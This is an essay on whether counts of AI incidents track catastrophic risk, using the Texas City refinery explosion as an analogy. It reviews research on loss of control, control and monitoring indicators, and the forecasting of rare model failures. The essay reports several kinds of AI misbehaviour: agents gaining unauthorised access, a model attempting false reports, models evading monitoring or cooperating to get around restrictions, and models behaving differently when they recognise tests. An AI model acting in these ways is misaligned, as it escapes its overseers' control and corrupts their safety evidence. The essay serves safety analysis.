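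The first premise is much weaker for AI agents that exceed their instructions. One feared catastrophe is a system that pursues something its developers didn't want, hides this from them and can't be stopped. OpenAI's published cases include agents that entered systems without permission and a model that tried to submit false reports. Like the high liquid levels in the tower at Texas City, these cases could be the beginning of the feared accident, but with a harmless ending.

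These events could also have more ordinary explanations, so they should not all be treated as rebellion. An agent may enter a website because its instructions were vague and the site was poorly protected, in which case clearer permissions would solve the problem.

There is some experimental evidence that minor misbehaviour goes together with worse misbehaviour. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, gave 13 AI models 29 sets of tests. From the results they calculated three scores for each model: how far it pursues aims its users did not intend, how capable it is of serious harm, and how well it can evade monitoring. They multiplied the three:

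loss-of-control score = misaligned motive × harmful capability × evasion of monitoring

A model with invented scores of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5 would get 0.2, because the scores are multiplied. A model with no misaligned motive would get zero, however capable it was.

The researchers then put the models through 400 simulated cases in which an agent could do something harmful. In some, it could pursue a hidden aim while appearing to obey, and in others it could cooperate with other AI systems to get around a restriction. They counted a failure only if the agent completed the harmful task and a second AI model that checked the record didn't detect it. Models with higher scores failed more often. The correlation was 0.84 across the 13 models and 0.57 when the researchers treated each model in each scenario separately.

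These correlations are high, but 13 models is a small sample. A standard calculation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.95 for the first correlation, and it assumes the 13 models are independent, although five were versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Huang and colleagues also designed each scenario around the same traits they had tested, so it isn't surprising that a model which deceives people in a short test also deceives them in a longer simulation that calls for deception. And the simulations represent the researchers' idea of how people could lose control of AI, which may be wrong.

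The study is still evidence against the claim that small failures are never related to large ones. It doesn't justify relying on incident totals, because the score depends on giving every model the same tests, which no incident database does. Agent cases are also a small part of the public record. Of the 257 entries that the AIID added in two batches between February and July 2026, 23 (9%) fell under agents and cybersecurity. The first premise is only about most incidents, so it is probably true, at least if a catastrophe would come from a single failure.

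### Catastrophe from many smaller harms

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University questions that condition. An existential catastrophe causes human extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover, so it is worse than most catastrophic failures. Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways in which AI could cause one. On the "decisive" path, an extremely capable system causes an abrupt disaster. On the "accumulative" path, many smaller harms gradually weaken society until it collapses after a shock it would once have survived.

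Kasirzadeh illustrates the second path with a story set in 2040. By then, AI-generated fakes have made public debate nearly impossible, and criminals regularly break into networked household devices. Governments watch everyone, and nobody trusts them. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents, leading to market crashes and riots. Because people no longer believe official information or one another, countries can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

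If a catastrophe would happen as Kasirzadeh describes, minor harms such as deepfakes would be among its causes. This differs from Heinrich's pyramid, where a minor accident, such as a slip on a refinery path, is a warning because it has the same causes as a major one. Preventing each minor harm would make society slightly more robust, even if that harm had no common origin with the cyberattack. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where individual emissions seem trivial but together do great damage.

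The story is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh says that researchers still need to test the idea with simulations. It assumes that the harms reinforce one another faster than societies can adapt. But people might adapt by learning to distrust videos, as most have learned to distrust scam emails. The story also ends with a simultaneous attack on three continents' power grids, which would be a catastrophic AI failure by itself. A reader could accept every detail and conclude that protecting power grids matters more than anything else in the story.

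Kasirzadeh answers two other objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19 to show how quickly a regional crisis can become global. The second is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is real and calls for better monitoring, with separate bodies watching different sectors and sharing what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole system.

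That proposal would require much more than counting incidents. Climate scientists can add up emissions because a tonne of carbon dioxide has much the same effect wherever it comes from, but AI incidents have no common unit. An obscure fake video and a theft of hundreds of millions of dollars each add one to the count, and the count doesn't measure how much people trust elections or how well a power grid would survive an attack. Kasirzadeh therefore gives a good reason to doubt the first premise but a much weaker one to doubt the second.

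### What the total can still indicate

Researchers who work on incident data mostly agree with the second premise. Abraham, Chen and colleagues write in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) that databases can't measure risk without knowing how widely people use the systems and how many of the incidents get reported. One of them, Sean McGregor, is from the organisation that runs the AIID.

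Abraham and colleagues tested what the AIID could do without this information. Like epidemiologists tracking a disease, they divided the development of an AI harm into six phases. They could check the result for self-driving cars, because California requires companies to report incidents and the distance their cars have driven. Phases inferred from the AIID alone agreed with the California data hardly more often than chance, with a kappa of 0.062, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They also found that experts who read the same data could identify changes that the statistics had missed. If news-based counts can't track a fairly common harm such as car crashes, they are unlikely to do better with a catastrophe that has never happened.

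The total number of incidents can fall while those most relevant to loss of control become more common. Suppose a database records 190 wrong answers and 10 unauthorised actions by agents in one year. The next year, better models halve the wrong answers to 95, but the unauthorised actions double to 20. The total falls from 200 to 115, a drop of more than 40%.

Still, the second premise doesn't quite follow from the first. If people give AI more work, both minor incidents and the risk of a catastrophe could increase, even if their causes are entirely separate. Similarly, large mines have more injuries and more deaths because more people work there. A rising incident count might be a sign of growing catastrophic risk, but only because it reflects, imprecisely, how much people use AI. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) sensibly proposes estimating trends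 in harm and in use separately.

Minor AI incidents and disasters might also share causes in the way a company is run. Kroll and colleagues describe organisations that reward speed, discourage bad news and blame users for accidents. A developer like that would probably release chatbots that give bad advice and also skimp on precautions against a disaster. But BP had many of these faults and an excellent injury rate, so incident counts may not reveal them in AI companies either. The public totals also combine many companies with very different habits.

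### Whether attention follows the count

The third premise was plainly true at BP. Hopkins and Maslen, writing about Texas City and the Gulf of Mexico blowout, observe that a company can concentrate on one kind of hazard and neglect the other, and that BP concentrated on personal safety. Its injury rate affected everyone's bonus. A public database of AI incidents, by contrast, can influence a developer only indirectly, through journalists, customers and lawmakers.

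The best-known experimental study of AI and public attention tested displacement in the opposite direction. Critics of warnings about human extinction often say that these warnings distract people from harms that AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines about existential risk, five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about the benefits of AI, while a control group read none.

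The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point in the two experiments that used a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In one experiment, people who had read the headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed significance after correction for multiple tests. The next and larger experiment found no such drop.

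The argument from Texas City depends on the reverse effect, that attention to frequent harms reduces concern about catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi could have tested this, because one of their groups read only about immediate harms, but their article discusses only the effects of the existential headlines. They have published their data, so someone else could run the test.

Even that result would settle little, because a person can worry about deepfakes and extinction at the same time, while a regulator with five inspectors can't send them everywhere. The experiments also measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

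Participants did rate immediate harms as considerably more likely than existential ones. The third premise would predict this, since people hear about immediate harms all the time. But the judgment is also reasonable, because those harms are already happening.

Some people openly want attention to move away from catastrophe. *Big bang, low bar* replies to a *Nature* editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors' request isn't evidence that attention did move.

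Counts of published research give the argument little support. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched the papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classified 2,874 as purely about AI safety, which includes loss of control and existential risk, and 2,959 as purely about AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms. If frequent incidents were drawing researchers away from catastrophic risk, ethics should have far more papers. However, safety research covers much besides catastrophes, such as protecting today's models against hackers, and the study left out papers not published at conferences. The similar counts are therefore weak evidence, but they don't suggest that one field is drawing researchers away from the other.

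Attention to one kind of harm may help with the other. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues that people should generally disbelieve claims that one AI worry crowds out another. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, and that concern about AI rises when messages deal with more immediate problems such as jobs and mental health. If so, people who first hear about AI through deepfakes might later support rules on frontier models. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, argues that too much talk of extinction can persuade the public that safeguards matter only in extreme situations, and can put off practical lawmakers who think it sounds like science fiction.

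### What lawmakers have done

The European Union's amendment of its AI Act is the clearest recent case of lawmakers choosing between AI risks. The European Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, and it came into force on 27 July 2026. It bans AI "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into sexual images. It also postpones the duties for many "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers, schools, lenders and police use to make decisions about people. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the ban applies from 2 December 2026, and the postponed duties start in December 2027 and August 2028.

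The ban fits the third premise fairly well, because sexual deepfakes are frequent, visible and easy to understand. But it doesn't follow the incident count closely. Between February and July 2026, the AIID added 23 incidents involving synthetic sexual images and 49 involving scams and consumer fraud. Fraud was already illegal everywhere, so lawmakers had less reason to act on it. They may also have been responding to the cruelty of the images rather than their number, and nothing suggests that they consulted a database.

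The postponement is evidence against the argument that everyday harms take regulators' attention away from disasters. The postponed duties address everyday harms, such as unfairly rejecting a job applicant or misjudging someone's credit, so if the argument were right, they should have been the last to be delayed. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* reported that industry got up to 16 extra months. Meanwhile, the AI Office, the EU body that receives risk reports on the most capable models, gained its full enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment also expanded the office's enforcement role.

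California and New York have gone further by passing laws aimed mainly at catastrophic risks from frontier developers. Huang and colleagues note that California's law, the EU's AI Act and a Chinese safety framework all cover loss of control. Lawmakers can evidently write rules for a catastrophic loss of control even though no database has ever recorded one.

These laws support a narrower version of the third premise. Lawmakers looked beyond the incident count when they chose to address catastrophes, but most of the reporting duties in the state laws begin only after somebody has been killed or injured.

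Whether the fourth premise, scarcity, holds depends on the resource. A legislature has a limited number of days, and an agency with few technical experts can't investigate every complaint. OSHA's use of injury rates to choose inspections mattered less than its shortage of specialists. If the AI Office misses something important, a lack of staff may also be a better explanation than misleading numbers. Other resources, such as a system that records what agents do, can help detect both minor breaches and far worse events.

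Nobody has shown whether incident counts are taking resources away from work on catastrophic risk, because that would require knowing what governments and companies would have done without the counts.

### The moral objection

The comparison can seem callous because it risks treating serious harms, such as classmates sharing a fake nude image of a teenager, as a distraction from something more important. Roytburg and Miller describe the complaint that focusing on existential risk leads to "deferred justice", in which people who are suffering now, often members of groups that already face discrimination, must wait until speculative dangers have been dealt with.

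Frequent harms may also do more damage in total. Suppose they cost $20 billion a year, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 a year, its expected cost is $1 billion a year, a twentieth of the cost of the frequent harms. If the chance is 1 in 10, its expected cost is $100 billion, five times as much. The two are equal at 1 in 50. These figures are invented, but they show that the objection can't be dismissed with a remark about the scale of disasters. (They also leave out extinction, for which a cost in dollars makes little sense.)

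The usual reply is that the argument is about what a count is evidence of, not whose suffering matters. BP's driving standard dealt with a major cause of death and probably saved lives, but BP was wrong to treat its success with everyday accidents as evidence that its towers were safe. Similarly, someone can work full time against deepfakes without believing that fewer deepfakes mean safer frontier models.

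That reply addresses only the first two premises. The fourth is that catastrophic risk gets less attention than it otherwise would. To say that it gets too little is a further claim, about priorities. Defending that claim requires an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is and a view on how to weigh possible deaths against actual injuries, and the Texas City case provides neither.

### Where the analogy is weak

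AI systems change within months, while the tower at Texas City had been doing the same job for many years. An engineer who studied its earlier startups in 2004 would have learned things that applied to the startup of March 2005. The 13 models in the study by Huang and colleagues included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models had overtaken both by the time the study appeared. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) attributes a lack of stable scientific consensus to the pace of change. This difference strengthens the case against relying on incident totals, but it also makes any better count that might replace them less reliable, because last year's agents may be a poor guide to next year's.

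*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, a February 2026 essay by an AI safety researcher and former physicist at an engineering firm, takes this point further. It uses the example of someone who fears that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Testing bombs a tenth and then a fifth as powerful wouldn't show that the full-sized bomb was safe. Likewise, a far more capable AI acting freely in the world might behave in ways that earlier systems never did. On this view, even a long run of harmless incidents involving agents offers little reassurance. Those incidents are much more useful as warnings if AI improves gradually and its accidents get worse in small steps, as the blog post on engineers' safety tools assumes.

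The lack of any AI catastrophe to learn from is a serious problem for the first premise. Refinery engineers knew what a vapour cloud explosion was, and BP had records of earlier releases from the same stack. Nobody can compare the causes of minor AI incidents with those of an AI catastrophe, so the claim that they differ rests on reasoning about how each would happen. The engineer writing for MIRI makes a similar point about superintelligent machines, saying that there are no past cases from which to calculate a failure rate. The lack of a catastrophe is an equal problem for people who confidently call an agent's unauthorised access a precursor, since a precursor is part of a known path to an accident.

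*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for frontier AI, says it is currently unclear which hazardous events developers should be trying to identify. Some researchers fear a superintelligent system that escapes control, others fear engineered diseases, and Kasirzadeh adds slow social decay. An incident that looks trivial on one of these views may be important on another, which is a reason to keep broad records, including of incidents that seem irrelevant today.

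The oil industry's practice supports keeping such records. As MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025) explains, petroleum companies often distinguish known risks, which they have formally documented, from unknown ones, and they investigate incidents partly to turn unknown risks into known ones. A single strange report can reveal an unknown risk even if the total number of reports is meaningless.

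Finally, a model may behave differently when someone is testing it, which a refinery alarm doesn't do. MIRI points out that in mature fields, the system under assessment can't actively subvert the assessment. People at Texas City did subvert it by signing for tests that nobody had completed, but a second technician could have found the jammed alarm in minutes. If a model recognises tests, a second tester may get the same misleading result as the first.

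This makes incidents in real use more valuable relative to laboratory tests, which is a reason not to ignore them. But the number of incidents can still be misleading. The former ExxonMobil engineer warns that if developers train a model to pass tests for deception, they may also be training it to deceive them more skilfully, which would turn evident failures into hidden ones. If developers trained their agents to avoid the kinds of misconduct that OpenAI has published, and the number of known cases then fell, the agents might have become more obedient or just harder to catch.

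## Indicators for catastrophic AI failure

AI developers who doubt a falling incident count can name a catastrophe, list the barriers that should prevent it, and measure how well those barriers work while nothing is going wrong. Similarly, an oil company can send technicians to test its alarms if it doubts a falling leak count.

### Two catastrophes and their barriers

Suppose first that someone with little training uses a model to make a biological weapon and kills thousands of people. Several barriers make this harder. The developer trains the model to refuse such requests, and separate classifier programs block dangerous answers. Staff review suspicious conversations and close accounts. Security measures stop thieves from copying the model's weights and running it without these safeguards.

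In the second catastrophe, an AI agent pursues an aim nobody gave it, gets into systems it was not supposed to use and keeps running when people try to stop it. To prevent this, the developer tests the model's behaviour before using it, limits its permissions, isolates the computers it works on and keeps a way to shut it down. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, divided this danger into pathways that include sabotage of research at other AI companies and of decisions inside major governments. Each pathway needs its own list of barriers, just as a refinery needs separate lists for towers and storage tanks.

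The process safety method might then produce measures like these:

| Catastrophe | Barrier | Leading indicator | Lagging indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Classifiers | Share of all conversations that pass through a working classifier | Dangerous answers that reached a user, found by reviewing a sample |
| Biological misuse | Protection of the weights | Share of mock break-ins that fail | Real cases of unauthorised access |
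| Loss of control | Isolation | Share of work environments that someone has checked for unintended connections | Times an agent reached a system outside its environment |
| Loss of control | Shutdown | Share of drills in which staff stop an agent in time | Agents that kept running after an order to stop |

The first row would have been useful at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's biological classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms through which contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access through these platforms. A setting meant for internal use had turned off blocking and logging, so a count of recorded dangerous answers on these platforms would have been zero, the same as if the classifiers had worked perfectly.

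Anthropic later used a model to search everything people had typed there, and it flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from other deliberate attempts to test the models' defences. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Like the jammed alarm at Texas City, the fault had apparently hurt nobody.

Even the leading indicator would have missed this fault if Anthropic had calculated it only for its customers' conversations. Its February risk report, published while the classifiers were still off, did not include the contractor platforms as a source of risk. BP's 2003 list of major risks had a similar gap.

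Companies often publish figures about their barriers that don't measure how often the barriers fail. Early data from Anthropic, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, show that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions trigger no safety fallback. Customers will want this figure, but it doesn't measure how often the fallback fails to trigger when it should. Anthropic (2026) also described cases of misuse, some of them biological, that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It chose these cases because they were notable or new, so they can't serve as a lagging indicator.

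Failures of isolation, which can be counted as an indicator for the second catastrophe, have already occurred. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to a mistake in the setup of another organisation's test environment, which let the models reach the internet. Checking the environment beforehand might have revealed the mistake.

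A few days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access rather than use isolation as a barrier, so a check for unintended connections would have found nothing wrong. Monitoring is another barrier whose coverage a developer can measure, and OpenAI says it monitors all agentic uses of its GPT-6 Astra model, including training and evaluation.

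### Risk indicators and control indicators

A new AI model can be much more dangerous than the one before it, so safeguards that were good enough last year may be inadequate now, even if they still work exactly as they did. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring both the danger and the safeguards.

A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of how dangerous a model or its surroundings have become, such as the model's score on a set of hacking exercises. A key control indicator is a measurable sign of how well the safeguards work. The developer sets thresholds for the two in pairs, so that if a model reaches a certain level of danger, the safeguards must reach a certain level of effectiveness. If the safeguards can't reach that level, development stops until they can.

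The thresholds depend on a risk tolerance, the amount of risk that society will accept. In aviation, the American regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. For AI, Campos and colleagues would like regulators to set the tolerance through a democratic process, but until they do, developers should at least state their own. In simplified form, the three quantities fit together like this:

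risk without safeguards × share of that risk the safeguards fail to remove ≤ risk tolerance

Suppose a model would create a 5% chance of a catastrophe each year without safeguards, and the highest tolerable chance is 0.1%. The safeguards must then remove at least 98% of the risk, since the remaining 2% is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. If the next model would create a 10% chance, its safeguards must remove at least 99%. These numbers are invented, and in practice the risk without safeguards is very hard to estimate.

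Campos and colleagues give a fictional example of a complete pair. If a model solves 60% of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, its developer must reach a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. To connect the exercises to the damage, they suggest asking experts which tasks a model would have to perform to make a criminal group noticeably more likely to succeed. They acknowledge that such links are still hard to establish.

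The control indicators come in three kinds. Containment indicators measure how hard it is to steal the model. Deployment indicators measure how well safeguards hold up in use, for example against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals). The third kind concerns assurance processes, which are meant to provide evidence that a model capable of causing harm won't do so. Campos and colleagues said that, as of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated such a process with strong guarantees for large language models.

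### What developers report

Developers' policies for managing catastrophic risks are called safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria based on the proposal by Campos and colleagues. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. No framework set a measurable standard for safeguards in use, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. None stated a risk tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity. OpenAI, for instance, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what probability of it would be acceptable.

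Three researchers worked on both papers, so the scores partly measure how closely companies agree with those researchers. A company's safeguards can also be better or worse than its framework promises. Still, if a company promises adequate safeguards without defining "adequate", outsiders can't check whether it has kept that promise.

Some of the most important thresholds and ratings in the 2026 documents are still expressed in words. A model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" level in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. GPT-6 Astra reached this level, and OpenAI responded by tightening the isolation of its systems, encrypting saved copies of the model and introducing an alignment evaluation that can block internal use. This follows the if-then pattern, but the "then" is a list of measures, and Campos and colleagues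 would also want a number that shows how well those measures work.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the document that reports the model's test results, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". The company raised the rating in August after the disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but wanted to reflect its uncertainty. That seems honest, but nobody can compare "low" with a tolerance of 1% a year, or tell how much risk the change represents.

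*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, describes how Anthropic's original 2023 policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, gives more prominence to regular risk reports and a safety roadmap. GovAI thought it better on balance for the company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow. A risk report can reveal more than a threshold does, as the disclosure about the contractor platforms shows, but it comes afterwards and doesn't bind the company to act at a particular point.

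Developers do publish numbers from individual tests. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0%.

This is a clear improvement, but zero failures should be interpreted as cautiously as a refinery's clean record over a decade. If there were 100 trials, a model with a true failure rate of almost 3% would have one chance in 20 of passing them all. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and added six days later that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

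### Forecasting the worst response

A test may use a few thousand prompts, while a popular model answers billions. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a model that complies with a forbidden request for one prompt in 100 million. A test with a million prompts would probably find nothing, but the model would comply about 100 times over ten billion prompts in real use.

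Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to forecast such failures from a test in which none occurs. A model can answer the same query differently each time. It may refuse one query 999 times in 1,000 and another 999,999 times in a million. A tester who asks each query once will almost certainly see two refusals, although the first query is much closer to working. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability, p, and they convert it to a score:

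score = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, implies that for many distributions the highest scores follow a nearly straight line:

log(share of queries above a score) = a × score + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of 100,000 queries, for example, they extend the line to find the score that one query in 100,000 would exceed.

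On this scale, a straight line means that every tenfold increase in queries multiplies log p by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast shrinks it by a third again at each step. (These numbers are invented, and the real method uses ten points instead of two.)

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
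|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

Many weak queries can be dangerous too. The chance that at least one of n queries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

A million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance succeed at least once with a probability of 63%.

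To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. In most experiments they calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than generating thousands of answers. They then used small sets of queries to forecast the worst result in large ones.

When forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, some of which used only 100 test queries, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The other 28% must therefore have missed by more than a thousandfold on average. A simpler method, which assumed that all the scores followed a normal distribution, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time,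 compared with 34% for the new method.

In a smaller experiment on whether an answer contained a key term from the instructions, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts. Jones and colleagues also wrote 100,000 sets of background instructions for a model and gave it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, but by 0.14 on questions where no test case had exceeded 0.5. A developer would most need a forecast in those cases. A multiple-choice answer is also weak evidence of what an agent would do with real access.

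### Why this can work when the injury pyramid fails

Heinrich's pyramid and this method both use common, mild events to estimate rare, severe ones, but Jones and colleagues compare events of the same kind. The same model can give the same harmful answer to one query half the time and to another only once in 10,000 attempts. A refinery could similarly record the highest liquid level during each startup and use those records to estimate how often the level would reach the top of the tower.

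The forecast also depends on the queries that came closest to failure. A thousand more harmless queries would hardly change the slope of the line, whereas an injury rate consists mostly of minor injuries. The researchers could also check their forecasts against large sets of queries with known results, which BP could never have done for explosions.

Schwarzer and Niekum examined when the method fails. It assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the test results and that the test includes the kinds of prompts that will cause the worst failures. They tried it on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast was about 60 times too low.

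If a rare kind of prompt is missing from the test, the line describes only the other prompts. Levels recorded only during normal operation at Texas City would have had the same gap, because the tower overfilled during startups. Attackers make the problem worse because they can learn from failed attempts and invent new kinds of prompts. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt. Their forecasts also cover only the harmful answer. Whether that answer leads to mass casualties depends on who reads it, the materials available and many other things the test doesn't measure.

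Other researchers estimate rare failures without extrapolating. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes making an unsafe version of a model, which gives harmful answers much more often, and then correcting for the difference between the two versions. With 500 samples, this can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 for a single query. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of severe behaviour in steps. If one prompt in ten reaches the first level of severity, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on, the probability of reaching the fourth level is 1 in 10,000. They tested this on models that ramble or repeat themselves, and the estimates varied substantially with the set of prompts they drew from. A model's failure rate therefore means little unless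 the prompts are specified.

OpenAI can use real conversations to forecast how a new model will behave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took about 1.3 million conversations with earlier models, removed the last answer from each and had a new model write a replacement. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and their forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release.

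The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model, although they did better where rates changed a lot. For new kinds of misbehaviour, the study set its detection threshold at about 3 in 100,000 conversations. Misbehaviour that occurs once in a billion conversations would be far too rare for this method to detect, but it could still happen over billions of conversations.

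### Weighing incidents by their potential

An incident database could weight its entries by how likely each was to lead to a catastrophe, as American regulators do with reactor events. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that in one year it records 1,000 wrong answers, each with a 1 in 1 billion chance of leading to catastrophe, and one unauthorised action by an agent, with a 1 in 10,000 chance.

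1,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 1/1,000,000

The one agent incident therefore carries 100 times as much catastrophic risk as all the wrong answers combined, although the wrong answers outnumber it 1,000 to 1 in a simple count.

The result depends entirely on the guessed probabilities. The figure of 1 in 10,000 might have come from four further things that would all have to happen: the agent would have to have an aim that conflicts with its developer's, reach an important system, go unnoticed until it was too late, and withstand attempts to shut it down. The incident scores 1 in 10,000 if each of these has a 1 in 10 chance, but 1 in 100 million if each has a 1 in 100 chance.

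| Chance of each of the four steps | Score of the agent incident | Compared with 1,000 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 times as much risk |
| About 1 in 32 | 1 in 1,000,000 | The same |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 | A hundredth of the risk |

Sensible people could easily disagree by a factor of ten about the probability of each step, and nobody can yet show who is right. Nuclear analysts can look up how often emergency generators fail to start, but nobody has a comparable record of AI agents that acquired a harmful aim and then resisted shutdown.

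The figure for wrong answers is just as uncertain. If the chance were one in 10 million instead of one in a billion, the wrong answers would match the agent's original score. Adding up their risks also assumes that they don't make one another worse, which Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harms calls into question.

Comparing two agent incidents is easier than comparing one with a wrong answer. Suppose that isolation normally stops nine agents in ten, and that it was working in one incident and switched off in the other. If the incidents are otherwise alike, the second is ten times as serious, because the chances of the remaining steps cancel out. A developer can test the isolation and so rank these two incidents without knowing how likely a catastrophe is. Ranking either of them against a wrong answer still requires guesses about everything else.

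### Models that recognise tests

Indicators based on a model's behaviour are less reliable if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of tests that gave Claude Haiku 4.5 opportunities to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. Its responses often described the situation as a test, and in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic explained that it did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in similar real situations.

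Newer models have the same problem. Forkast reported that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs of test recognition in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that it had removed most of the clues from its test environment by making it more realistic, but that the tasks themselves could still reveal that the model was being tested. It expected more capable models to recognise its tests more easily.

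Suppose a model would misbehave in 1% of real cases but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a random 41% of tests, testers will measure a rate of 0.59%, which is fairly close to the true rate. But if it recognises 99% of the most extreme scenarios, their estimate for those will be 100 times too low. Developers therefore can't use an average recognition rate to judge how far to trust the tests that matter most for catastrophes.

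Making tests realistic helps keep models from recognising them. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, models showed signs of suspecting they were being tested about as often as they did in real traffic. But ordinary conversations rarely give a model the chance to cause a catastrophe, so developers will still need artificial scenarios to test whether it would.

A better answer is to rely more on indicators that don't depend on the model's cooperation. For example, an engineer can check whether a classifier is running, or whether a test environment has an open internet connection, without querying the model.

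### Indicators that become targets

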